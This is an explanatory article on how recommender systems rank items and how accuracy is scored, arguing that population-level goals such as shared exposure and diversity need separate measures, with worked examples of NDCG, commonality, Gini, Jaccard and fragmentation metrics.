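# Trade-offs between ranking utility and social goals such as shared exposure in recommender systems

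## How recommenders rank items and how their accuracy is scored

Recommender systems choose which films, songs, news stories or posts each user of a service sees first. Researchers mostly compare them by how well they predict what each person will like. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) scored about twenty recommenders on a set of film ratings. The most accurate one was among the worst at giving all users a shared familiarity with under-represented films, such as those by women directors or from outside the West.

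Accuracy in this sense means ranking utility, or how well a ranked list serves an individual user's preferences. Shared familiarity with certain films is a social objective, meaning a goal for a whole population. To see how a system can be accurate and still do badly for a population, readers need to know how it ranks items and what the usual accuracy scores measure.

### From a catalogue to a feed

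A large service has too many items to run an elaborate model on all of them every time someone opens the app, so engineers build recommenders as pipelines that narrow the choice in stages. In *Beyond Personalization*, a lecture at TU Wien, Neidhardt (2026) gives rough orders of magnitude: out of a billion items, about a thousand become candidates, about a hundred remain after ranking, and about ten reach the screen.

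The pipeline starts by gathering candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the code X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025 collects about 1,700 posts per request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources that search for posts matching the user's past interests and interactions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers only posts from friends, followed Pages and joined groups. A lightweight model picks about 500 of these.

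A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. The code that X released in May 2026 predicts fifteen actions, including liking, replying to, reposting or lingering on a post, and muting or blocking its author. It scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

Next the system combines the predictions into one number, usually a weighted sum:

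S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Unwelcome actions such as blocking carry negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights X published in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With these weights, a post that a user will like with probability 0.30, repost with probability 0.05 and reply to with probability 0.02 scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.47. A more argumentative post, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04, scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.575 and ranks higher, although the user is much less likely to like it.

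In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. That change alone would bring the two scores to 0.30 and 0.235 and reverse the order. These posts are invented and their scores are close. In Li and Gao's simulation, which used posts about the 2024 US election, the new weights barely changed the overall order. Li and Gao distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

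Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score, usually with some corrections. Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's 2025 code handles one post, a paying subscriber's reply, for a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The post had to be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer. After scoring, the default settings multiplied its score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 56% of the original score. X can override those defaults, and the released code lists all 30 ranking weights as zero, so outsiders cannot tell which values X uses. Other corrections, known as re-ranking, reorder the list for variety, safety, freshness or business reasons. Meta, for instance, tries to avoid showing several videos in a row.

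Some newer systems combine these stages. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, generates a whole list with a single model. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6% of the staged design's. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a compromise in which one part of a model proposes items and another ranks them, both using the same encoding of the user's history. Both designs still produce a list for one user, so the same accuracy scores apply.

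### Collaborative filtering and the simple baselines

A standard source of these predictions is collaborative filtering, which infers a person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar taste. The data form a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. In the data that Ferraro and colleagues used, 6,040 users had given about a million ratings to 3,900 films, so only about 4% of the cells were filled. The task is to predict the rest. A common technique, matrix factorisation, assigns a short list of numbers to each user and each film. It adjusts them until multiplying a user's numbers by a film's numbers, and adding up the results, roughly reproduces the known ratings. Nobody chooses what the numbers represent, but users who liked the same films end up with similar numbers, and a film that only one of them has seen gets a high predicted score for the other. The most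 accurate system in the 2022 test, Bayesian personalised ranking with matrix factorisation (BPRMF), is of this kind. It is trained to rank the films a user has chosen above those the user has not.

Researchers usually compare personalised recommenders with a couple of baselines that ignore personal taste. A popularity baseline ranks items by how many people have already consumed them, so everyone gets nearly the same list. A random baseline shuffles the catalogue. The comparison shows how much a personalised method adds, which is sometimes less than its developers hoped. Bekavac and Mayer recall a replication effort in which simple baselines of various kinds outperformed 11 of 12 neural recommenders from prestigious conferences. The two baselines also differ in shared exposure, the degree to which many users see the same things. Popularity ranking produces a great deal of it, but only for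 items that are already popular, while a random shuffle favours no item.

### Precision, recall and NDCG

Suppose a recommender shows Maria a ranked list of five films. Three films in the catalogue count as relevant for her, say because she rated them 4 or 5 out of 5. Two of those three are in the list, at ranks 2 and 5.

Precision is the share of the list that is relevant:

Precision@K = (relevant items in the top K) / K

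For Maria that is 2/5 = 0.40. Recall is the share of the relevant items that made it onto the list:

Recall@K = (relevant items in the top K) / (all relevant items)

Here it is 2/3, or about 0.67. Both scores would stay the same if Maria's two films moved to the top of the list, which is a drawback, since people pay more attention to the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes order into account. It starts from DCG, which gives each item credit for its relevance, r, and shrinks the credit as the rank k grows:

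DCG@K = the sum, over ranks k = 1 to K, of r(k) / log₂(k + 1)

With r equal to 1 for a relevant film and 0 for any other, Maria's film at rank 2 earns 1/log₂3 = 0.63 and the film at rank 5 earns 1/log₂6 = 0.39, so DCG is 1.02. The normalisation divides this by the DCG of the best possible list, which would put all three relevant films first and earn 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13:

NDCG@5 = 1.02 / 2.13 ≈ 0.48

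Moving the same two films to ranks 1 and 2 would raise NDCG to 0.77 and leave precision and recall where they were.

### From rank to exposure

The discount in DCG is a convention, and the logarithm does not come from any particular account of how people read a list. A browsing model supplies one. In the model that Ferraro and colleagues adopted, the user looks at the first item and then, after each item, carries on with probability γ or stops with probability 1 − γ. To reach rank k the user must have carried on k − 1 times, which has probability γ^(k−1). The probability of reaching rank k and stopping there is therefore

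p(k) = (1 − γ)γ^(k−1)

If γ is 0.8, a user looks at five items on average when the list is long. Here is how the model compares with the weights implicit in the accuracy scores:

| Rank | Weight in precision@5 | Weight in DCG | Chance of reaching the rank (γ = 0.8) | Chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
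| 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

An item's exposure is the probability that the user sees it, which is the probability that the user reaches its rank. Maria sees the film at rank 2 with probability 0.80 and the film at rank 5 with probability 0.41. A more impatient user, with γ at 0.5, would see the film at rank 5 with probability of about 0.06. Some systems randomize their lists, and an item's exposure is then an average over the ranks where it might appear. A film that appears at rank 1 half the time and at rank 5 otherwise has an exposure of about 0.70 for Maria.

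Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, show that exposure and accuracy are closely related. If position weights are read as attention, the usual utility of a ranking is the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by its exposure. Precision amounts to assuming that people look at exactly K items with equal care, and DCG to assuming that attention fades slowly. Designers can also use exposure without relevance to measure other goals. Ferraro and colleagues use the stopping probabilities to calculate the fraction of a category's films a user has seen by the time they stop browsing. They use this fraction to compute commonality, their measure of whether every user becomes familiar with that category.

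### Offline tests and live measurement

To compute any of these scores, researchers need to know which items are relevant to which users. In an offline test, they get this from a log of ratings, clicks or purchases. They hide part of the log, train the recommender on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of its lists. Maria's three relevant films would be ones whose ratings were left out of the training data. Offline tests are inexpensive, and other researchers can repeat them. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count in which more than 70% of published studies in the field rely on such tests.

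Accuracy scores depend on how the test data is held out. A random split might put 80% of interactions into training and divide the rest between tuning and testing, but then the system can train on what people did in June and be tested on what they did in May. Splitting by date avoids this and is closer to real use.

A harder problem is that the log has no entry for most pairs of users and films, so recommending a film that Maria would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how much this distorts comparisons. They ranked 97 configurations of recommendation models by ordinary offline tests on some 32 million film ratings, and again by fuller judgments from 51 users, who had gone through a large pool of recommended films and marked how much they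 wanted to watch each one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. For ten-film lists and films that users were very interested in, the best offline design reached only 0.29, which means the rankings agreed on roughly 65 of every 100 pairs of models, compared with 50 expected by chance. For hundred-film lists, the best figure was 0.43.

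The panel had only 51 people, but the result is still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences in offline NDCG. A wide gap, such as one between a good personalised method and a random shuffle, is probably more reliable.

An operator with a running service can instead measure engagement through users' clicks, time spent, purchases and return visits. The usual method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the recommender and compares the groups. An offline test uses records of what people did while an older system chose what they saw. In a live test, people respond to the new system, and over time their responses change the data it trains on. Mancino and colleagues note that offline tests leave out this feedback.

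*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that detecting small effects in live tests takes millions of users and weeks of running time, so companies use offline scores to weed out most ideas and test only the rest on real people. How well this filtering works depends on the offline score, and it can be checked. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran a large live experiment at the online retailer OTTO, where a single model served several groups of users, with a different profile of offline scores for each group. Some of the offline scores correlated with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold.

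Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, shows that a live A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline comparison does. An offline comparison scores both algorithms on the same records, so chance errors tend to push both estimates in the same direction and partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. An A/B test scores each algorithm on a different group, so the errors are separate and don't tend to cancel in this way.

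### Averages over single users

Whichever score researchers choose, they compute it for one user at a time and then take the mean:

Utility of the system = (1/n) × (utility for user 1 + … + utility for user n)

Precision, recall and NDCG compare each person's list with that person's relevant items. Ferraro and colleagues object that these scores therefore do not measure what a recommender does across a population.

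Accuracy metrics do not measure whether users see the same items. Suppose Maria and Tom would each enjoy films A and B, but each can be recommended only one. One recommender shows film A to both, while another shows A to Maria and B to Tom. Under either system, each user's precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and NDCG for a one-item list is 1. Average engagement in a live test, measured by viewing time, would also be the same if both films held their viewers equally well.

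## Why shared exposure is treated as a social goal, and who decides what is shared

A designer needs a reason beyond accuracy to prefer showing Maria and Tom the same film. The most developed one comes from public service broadcasting.

### Universality, diversity and citizenship

Public service media, such as the BBC and its Canadian and Australian counterparts, answer to the public, often receive public money, and aim to be independent of government, with imperfect success. Over the past century, broadcasters and media scholars have developed principles for what such a service should offer. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) uses three of these principles as a guide for recommenders of films, music and books: universality, diversity and citizenship. Two computer scientists and two scholars of media and culture wrote the paper. One of them, the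 anthropologist Georgina Born, has studied the BBC for more than two decades.

Universality of access means that the whole population can use the service for free, and universality of genre means that it carries everything from news and education to entertainment. Social and cultural universality, the kind that bears on shared exposure, means that the service should meet the needs of minorities as well as the majority, and also give the whole population some experiences in common. These two aims can conflict. A broadcaster with a separate channel for every group might serve each of them well without giving them any shared experiences.

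Diversity can refer to content, such as the range of genres and styles, or to source, meaning who made a work and where. A wider range of makers probably leads to a wider range of works, but doesn't guarantee it. Citizenship means the service treats its audience as members of a political community as well as consumers.

The idea of cultural citizenship connects these principles. In 1950 the sociologist T. H. Marshall divided citizenship into civil, political and social elements. Later theorists added a cultural one, which includes a right to be visible in public culture, to be portrayed with dignity, and to keep and pass on a distinct identity. Ferraro and colleagues argue that media can support this kind of citizenship only if they offer diverse culture and make some of it common to everyone.

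### From broadcasting to recommenders

The argument for applying these principles to recommenders is that they now do much of the selecting that publishers, gallery owners and impresarios used to do, and for far more people. Each recommendation has a small effect, but together they influence what a population knows and likes. If operators have this influence whether they want it or not, they ought to consider what purpose it should serve. Ferraro and colleagues took from broadcasting the goal that all users should become familiar with a varied body of culture, and built their commonality measure to track it.

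Part of the case for extending shared exposure to all users comes from the theorist Michael Warner, who holds that a public is a group of people brought together by being addressed by the same things, such as songs, films and political news. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotion is part of ethical reasoning and that people learn to feel for strangers partly through the arts. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote that the quality of life of ethnic minorities "depends on the whole society knowing more about the 'black experience'".

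Hall's claim gives the clearest reason to consider every user's exposure, not only the average. Suppose a service gives films by black directors a large share of its recommendations, but shows them only to people who already watch such films. The directors get their exposure and the average is high, but most people learn nothing new. Ferraro and colleagues therefore think the usual fairness measures, which average exposure over users, are not enough.

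This case is philosophical, as its proponents acknowledge. It rests on the assumption that recommenders have a cumulative influence, which they say researchers in their field have yet to study. They also say they have no later outcome to validate commonality against, whereas a developer can check an accuracy score against clicks or purchases.

The measure also does not fully capture Warner's idea. If Maria sees two West African films and Tom sees two different ones, they can count as equally familiar with West African cinema even though they have no film in common to talk about.

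### Sunstein's common framework

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had reached a similar conclusion from political theory before personalised feeds were widespread. *Should it have been called Republic.com 1.5?*, Jenkins's review of one of Sunstein's books, summarises the argument that democracy needs people to come across views they did not look for and to have a range of common experiences that act as social glue. Newspapers and broadcasters with a general audience used to supply both. Sunstein wrote in *The Daily We* (2001) that the unchosen material they carried gave a diverse society "something like a common framework for social experience".

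Some of Sunstein's evidence concerns what happens when like-minded people talk mainly to each other. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* describes an experiment in which liberals and conservatives discussed issues such as climate policy and same-sex civil unions. Each camp held some variety of opinion before the discussions and much less afterwards. Sunstein found something similar among US appeals court judges. The gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels and 30% on panels drawn from a single party. These results are a reason to mix people who disagree, but they don't show that it matters whether everyone has watched the same programme.

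In *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, Schudson accepts that a democracy needs common experience but thinks most of it comes from everyday life. Americans share a language, fairly uniform schooling, public holidays, the weekend and the same fast-food chains. Schudson adds that a century earlier, Protestants could much more easily wall themselves off from Catholics, or Democrats from Republicans. On this view, Sunstein's worry is exaggerated. But Schudson wrote before the smartphone, and the premise that people do not live much of their lives through the media is harder to accept today. Times Higher Education's *Loyal to 'The Daily Me'* argues against Sunstein that the internet can bring the whole world together around a major event faster than any earlier medium could.

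### Theories of democracy disagree

*Pointing at the Wrong Villain* (Weinberger, 2017) traces Sunstein's position to a deliberative idea of democracy, in which citizens reason together about public questions. People who hold other ideas of democracy may want other things from the media. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes types of recommender to match the main theories of democracy. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) then works out what each theory implies for fragmentation, the average difference between the news stories recommended to different users.

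| Theory of democracy | What a news recommender should do | Should users see the same stories? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people pursue their own interests | Not necessarily, and high fragmentation is acceptable |
| Participatory | Equip people to play an active part in society | Yes, the same topics, though not always the same articles |
| Deliberative | Present many opinions on the issues at the centre of public debate | Yes |
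| Critical | Give marginalised people a hearing | Yes, so that society as a whole notices imbalances of power |

A liberal can accept a feed of cat videos and celebrity news if the user has freely chosen it. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues think a liberal recommender should still tell people about prominent issues, especially around elections, so everyone would get a small core of the same news. A participatory recommender can give two people articles of different length and difficulty about the same strike. Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* that what matters for a common public sphere is whether people read about the same events, even if the articles differ.

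The entry for critical theory is the least certain, because someone who wants marginalised people to be heard could be satisfied if each user heard different unfamiliar voices. Polimeno and colleagues also consider fragmentation relevant mostly to the liberal and participatory theories. The four theories don't cover the whole field, either. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax (2022) objects that the debate draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative thought and neglects agonism, the view that conflict is a lasting and healthy part of politics.

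Most of these theories favour some shared news, but they differ on what people should share and why. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the theories and leave each media company to choose in line with its mission. That seems reasonable for a newspaper with a known editorial line, but less so for a platform with a billion users and no declared view of democracy. The argument for shared news also doesn't carry over directly to films and songs. Every voter arguably needs to know that an election is coming, but there is no film that everyone needs to see in the same way, so the case for shared culture has to rest on arguments like Nussbaum's and Hall's.

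### Objections and replies

Liberal critics have long accused the media of patronising their audiences. Helberger notes that personalised recommendation answers this complaint by responding to what individual users want. Showing everybody some films that an editor thinks they ought to know looks like a return to paternalism.

Defenders of the broadcasting tradition reply that this objection treats people's tastes as fixed. They argue that taste develops through what people encounter, so a service that always offers more of the same also shapes taste. They borrow the literary theorist Hans-Robert Jauss's idea that audiences want works to go beyond what they have learned to expect. In the late 1990s, for instance, the BBC's pop station Radio 1 adopted the policy "New Music First" and played new bands that commercial stations would not risk playing. A recommender trained on logs of past listening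 is poorly suited to this because it can only extrapolate from what earlier listeners played.

The reply rebuts the idea that a recommender could be neutral, but it does not show that any particular editor will choose well. A service can also reduce the paternalism by mixing the promoted items into a personal list, where users can still skip them.

Another objection is that the common culture may just be the majority's culture. Sunstein worries about the loss of shared experiences, but these came largely from media made by and for the majority, and until the 1980s public broadcasters tended to treat their audience as one fairly uniform nation. Ferraro and colleagues try to meet this objection by making under-represented work what everyone shares. Their stated aims are to counter racist and sexist bias, correct the neglect of non-Western work, and encourage progressive cultural change.

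People who don't share those aims may feel that one group's cultural policy has merely replaced another's. Ferraro and colleagues point out that others could apply their measure, commonality, to different categories. But this also means that a nationalist government could use it just as effectively to check that every citizen had been shown the patriotic films it favoured.

The measure also needs labels, which can become fixed categories. In their film test, Ferraro and colleagues used categories such as female directors, independent film, films in languages other than English, and films from eleven regions of the world. Under these labels, the system treats a director who makes thrillers in Dakar as a West African director. The researchers criticise fairness measures for relying on fixed definitions of identity and genre, and they want communities to keep revising the categories. In the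 experiments, however, they had to use the labels in their datasets, and they took the editors' role themselves.

Better labels would be hard to get. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found no method that consistently identifies members of minorities in news text. They also warn that gender classifiers typically recognise only two genders and so misclassify transgender people.

Popular items already give people plenty in common without an editor's help. Developers usually regard popularity bias as a fault, but reducing it may also reduce what their users have in common. Ferraro and colleagues argue that relying on popularity for shared exposure would produce a common culture with little diversity, because recommenders often favour popular work that is Western, in English and from major producers.

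This answer shows that shared exposure is only part of what they want. Someone with concerns closer to Sunstein's might be content for people to share hits, since two strangers can talk about a blockbuster as easily as about a neglected masterpiece. Whether popularity is enough therefore depends on why one wants people to share things.

### Editors who answer to a community

Most of these objections are ultimately about who chooses the categories. Ferraro and colleagues would give the choice to human editors who answer to a "value community", a group of people with a common cultural interest, such as a genre of music. Its members vary in expertise and often disagree, but over time they reach a rough and changing agreement about what is valuable. Editors would draw on that agreement to select categories and use the commonality measure to track how familiar the population was becoming with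 each one. They would adjust their choices as the community's views changed.

The proposal tries to avoid both a lone gatekeeper, whose taste shapes what everybody sees, and a purely statistical approach. An algorithm could easily find categories that get little exposure, but showing people more of some of them may do nothing for diversity or mutual understanding. An editor can judge which categories would help and can be asked to defend the choice.

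It is less clear how the accountability would work in practice. Someone has to decide which communities count and what happens when an editor ignores them. The people who oversee the editor also differ from the people who live with the results. Jazz enthusiasts may be good judges of which jazz deserves a wider audience, but that audience consists mostly of other people, who have no say.

### Co-design and multistakeholder evaluation

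Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommending With, Not For* that when designers pursue social good in the usual way, they risk paternalistically imposing their own idea of it. They propose co-design instead, which would give the people affected by a recommender system a say. Co-design draws on a tradition that began in the Scandinavian labour movement, where workers sought influence over the technology they had to use.

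Users can be involved in designing a recommender to different degrees. At the lowest level, designers consult them about their preferences. At higher levels, users contribute to decisions, then help steer the project, and finally have an equal say in its goals and outcomes. Critics say many participatory AI projects stop at a single workshop or focus group. With full participation, users, creators and other affected people would help decide which data the system uses, which items it favours, how to evaluate it and whether it is fit to launch. They might also conclude that they don't need a recommender at all.

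Shared exposure would be difficult to address through co-design. Ekstrand and colleagues note that participants can judge an interface from their own experience, but that nobody can tell from a single list whether creators are getting equal opportunities. Shared exposure poses the same problem, because one user's recommendations do not show what other users receive. Participants would need tools that present the whole population's exposure in a form non-experts can understand, and Ekstrand and colleagues note that researchers still have to develop evaluation methods for non-experts. They also expect co-design to start with small systems, because a manageable design team can hardly represent a global user base. Co-design would therefore reach the largest platforms last, even though decisions about common content would affect the most people there.

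Multistakeholder evaluation requires less of an operator, because evaluators can audit an existing system without redesigning it. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) use the term for any assessment of recommendations from the standpoint of several groups. For a music service, these might include listeners, record labels, songwriters, concert venues and the company itself. Evaluators work out what each group values, turn those values into goals, and choose a measure for each goal.

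The groups will often disagree. In a hypothetical example from Burke and colleagues, the company earns more by favouring popular artists, while lesser-known artists lose the visibility they need to build an audience. An audit can reveal such a conflict, but someone still has to decide how to resolve it.

There are also practical obstacles. The usual datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the consumer, and Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners reported having little leeway to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. The benefits of a common culture, if they exist, also go to society at large, and none of the commercial parties has much reason to argue for them. However, the scheme has a category for third parties who are affected by the system but never use it, so an evaluator could include the general public there.

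These proposals can be combined. For example, a co-design team could appoint editors, and an audit could then check how the editors' choices affected each group.

### What practitioners mean by diversity

How staff think about these choices matters if media organisations are to make them. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve people at three Dutch public organisations: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. All three organisations were developing a recommender or considering one. The researchers also gave each participant fifteen items from the organisation's field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five, explaining their reasons as they chose.

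Eleven of the twelve participants talked about balancing categories or topics. The background of the people who make or appear in the content came up nearly as often. Beyond that, the answers varied widely. Some participants made the five items different from one another, while others looked for single items that contained several perspectives, such as a political programme with guests from most major parties. Others wanted users to recognise themselves in what they were shown, but also to have their horizons broadened. Participants also compared the selection with the world outside, either to mirror it, for instance by giving parties space in proportion to their seats, or to correct it, as with one librarian who wanted to make up for a catalogue dominated by white American men.

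None of these approaches involves checking whether different users see the same things. One participant at the broadcaster even associated diversity with users seeing different things, saying that with personalisation "we don't want people to all get the same thing recommended". The same participant said colleagues confused this idea with pluralism, which means showing a topic from several perspectives. A system could do well on either measure and still show its users few of the same items. Participants also disagreed about popular items. Some wanted to recommend them because users were probably looking for them, while one saw no need to give them more exposure because a popular item was "going to be on the website probably anyway".

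The sample is small, eleven of the participants were white and nine were men, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of items influenced which kinds of diversity people mentioned. The study therefore can't show which meaning of diversity is most common, but it does show that staff at similar organisations, and even within one organisation, use the word for different and sometimes conflicting goals. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation should spell out what it means by diversity. An organisation that wants shared exposure would have to name it separately, since staff told to increase diversity may well not think of it.

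### Knowing that others have seen it

The news organisation in the Dutch study already provides shared exposure without its recommender. Everyone who opens its app first sees a front page where editors have put the most important news of the moment, so readers can assume that others have seen the same headlines.

A personalised list gives them no such assurance. For Warner, the members of a public are aware that they have something in common. The commonality measure does not capture this awareness, as its designers concede. It counts a song as shared when the service has put it in everyone's personal recommendations, even though each listener sees it under a heading such as "Recommended for you". Maria and Tom could hear the same song on the same morning and have no reason to mention it to each other. To create a public in Warner's sense, a service would also have to change its interface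 to mark the items shown to many people and give users somewhere to talk about them.

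## Measures of diversity and shared exposure

To measure shared exposure, an evaluator has to compare users with each other. Accuracy scores can't measure it, and most diversity scores do so only indirectly, because they describe the variety in one person's list or how evenly a service spreads its recommendations over the catalogue.

### Variety within one user's list

The usual measure of individual diversity is intra-list distance (ILD). The evaluator chooses a distance δ between items, for example 0 for two films of the same genre and 1 for films of different genres, and averages it over every pair in a list of K items:

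ILD = (sum of δ(i, j) over all pairs) / (K(K − 1)/2)

A list of five films contains ten pairs. If three are thrillers and two are documentaries, six of the pairs contain one of each, so intra-list diversity (ILD) is 0.6. Five thrillers would score 0, and five films from five different genres would score 1.

Ferraro and colleagues use a version that allows for rank. It weights each pair with the stopping probabilities p from the browsing model:

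EILD = the sum, over all pairs with i above j, of p(i) × p(j − i) × δ(i, j)

When γ is 0.8, a difference between the films at ranks 1 and 2 counts about twice as much as a difference between the films at ranks 4 and 5.

Both versions depend on the choice of distance. News researchers often calculate it from the words in the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tried this in *RADio* on Microsoft News data, and all four personalised recommenders scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Almost any two news articles use different words, so a score near the maximum is weak evidence that readers get a range of opinions. A distance based on sources or viewpoints would be more informative, but researchers rarely use one.

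Category entropy needs no distance, only labels. If p(c) is the share of a user's list that belongs to category c, then

H = −(the sum, over categories, of p(c) × log₂ p(c))

A list of three thrillers and two documentaries has a genre entropy of 0.97, compared with 0 for five thrillers and 2.32 for five films of different genres. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) track entropy over repeated rounds of recommendation to see whether people's feeds are narrowing.

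Neither distance nor entropy takes any account of what the user wants, and a random list can do well on both. A category-aware form of NDCG, called α-NDCG, combines variety with relevance. It replaces the relevance r(k) in DCG with a gain that shrinks each time a category comes up again:

gain(k) = the sum, over the categories c of the item at rank k, of r(k) × (1 − α)^n(c)

n(c) is the number of relevant items from category c that the user has already passed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for repetition. As with ordinary NDCG, the evaluator divides the total by the total for the best possible list.

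Suppose Maria's three relevant films are two thrillers and a documentary, and α is 0.5. A list with a thriller at rank 2 and the documentary at rank 5 scores 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. If the other thriller is at rank 5 instead, it counts for half as much as the documentary would, and the total is 0.63 + 0.19 = 0.82. The best possible list has a thriller first, the documentary second and the other thriller third, for a total of 1.88. Dividing by 1.88 gives an α-NDCG of 0.54 for the mixed list and 0.44 for the list with two thrillers, while ordinary NDCG is 0.48 for both.

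The drawback is that an irrelevant item adds nothing to the score, however different it is. In an offline test, the score therefore rewards variety only within tastes a person has already shown.

Evaluators average all of these scores over users, so a very varied list for Maria can make up for a monotonous one for Tom. The average is also the same whether a million people all get the same five varied films or each get their own five, equally varied.

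### Spread across the whole population

Aggregate diversity concerns the recommendations that all users receive together. Its simplest measure is coverage:

Coverage = (items recommended to at least one user) / (items in the catalogue)

One recommendation to one person is enough for an item to count, so coverage can be complete even when nearly everyone sees the same thing. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, shows how uneven the distribution is. If the service recommends item i to s(i) users, the catalogue has n items, and s̄ is the average of s, then

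Gini = (the sum, over all i and j, of |s(i) − s(j)|) / (2n²s̄)

It is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations, and close to 1 when a few items out of a large catalogue get them all.

The effective number of items expresses the same unevenness as a count. If q(i) is item i's share of all recommendations, then

N = 1 / (q(1)² + q(2)² + … + q(n)²)

A service with an effective number of 50 is as concentrated as one that divides its recommendations equally among 50 items. Some researchers use 2 to the power of the entropy instead, which gives somewhat higher figures when the distribution is uneven.

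Here is how the three measures behave for a catalogue of four films and 100 users, each of whom gets one recommendation:

| Users who get films A, B, C and D | Coverage | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.0 |

*Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a paper on software for testing news recommenders, notes that researchers often use the Gini coefficient and intra-list distance as proxies for diversity. The two can give opposite results. A service that gave everyone the same five films from five genres would have the highest possible intra-list distance, but its Gini coefficient would be close to 1, which means that its recommendations are concentrated on a few items.

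These totals also determine how much people share on average. An item recommended to s users is common to s(s − 1)/2 pairs of them. Adding this up over all items and dividing by the number of pairs gives the average number of items that two users have in common. When the population is large and every list has K items, the result simplifies to

Average number of shared items ≈ K² / N

With ten-item lists and an effective number of 50, two users share two items on average. If a designer raises the effective number to 500 by promoting obscure items, the average falls to 0.2. For lists of a fixed length, spreading recommendations more evenly is therefore the same as reducing the average overlap.

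### Pairwise overlap

The totals don't show who shares with whom. For that, an evaluator has to compare lists pair by pair, usually with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either:

J(u, v) = (items in both lists) / (items in at least one of the lists)

Two five-film lists with two films in common contain eight different films, so J is 2/8 = 0.25. The evaluator then takes the mean over all pairs of users. Yang and colleagues computed this mean for simulated shoppers who got five products at a time. After 15 rounds it ranged from 0.01 to 0.22, depending on the recommender and the type of product. If every pair shared exactly one product out of five, the mean would be 0.11.

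Averaging over pairs of users hides the pattern of sharing. Suppose four users each get two of the films A, B, C and D. In a divided population, two users get A and B while the other two get C and D. In a chain, the four lists are AB, BC, CD and DA. In both cases every film reaches two people, so coverage, Gini and the effective number are identical. But the mean Jaccard index is 0.33 in the divided population and 0.22 in the chain. By this measure the population with two closed camps has more in common, whereas someone with Sunstein's worries would conclude the opposite. The full set of pairwise scores would reveal the camps, because every pair in the divided population has either everything or nothing in common.

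The Jaccard index also ignores order, and it works on exact items. Two newspaper reports of the same election result count as entirely different.

### Fragmentation

Vrijenhoek and colleagues designed their fragmentation measure to deal with both problems. They group articles into story chains, which are sets of articles about the same event or issue, and compare the ranked stories that two users receive. They considered Kendall's τ for the comparison but rejected it, because it doesn't suit lists with few items in common and treats a disagreement at the bottom as seriously as one at the top. Instead they use rank-biased overlap:

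RBO = (1 − s) × (A(1) + s × A(2) + s² × A(3) + …)

A(d) is the share of the top d stories that the two lists have in common, and s, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. The weights equal the stopping probabilities in the browsing model, so RBO is the expected overlap between the stories two people have seen if both stop at the same random point. Fragmentation is 1 − RBO, averaged over all pairs of users. It is 0 when everyone gets the same stories in the same order and 1 when no two users get any of the same stories.

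A service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs, so in practice an evaluator would have to take a sample.

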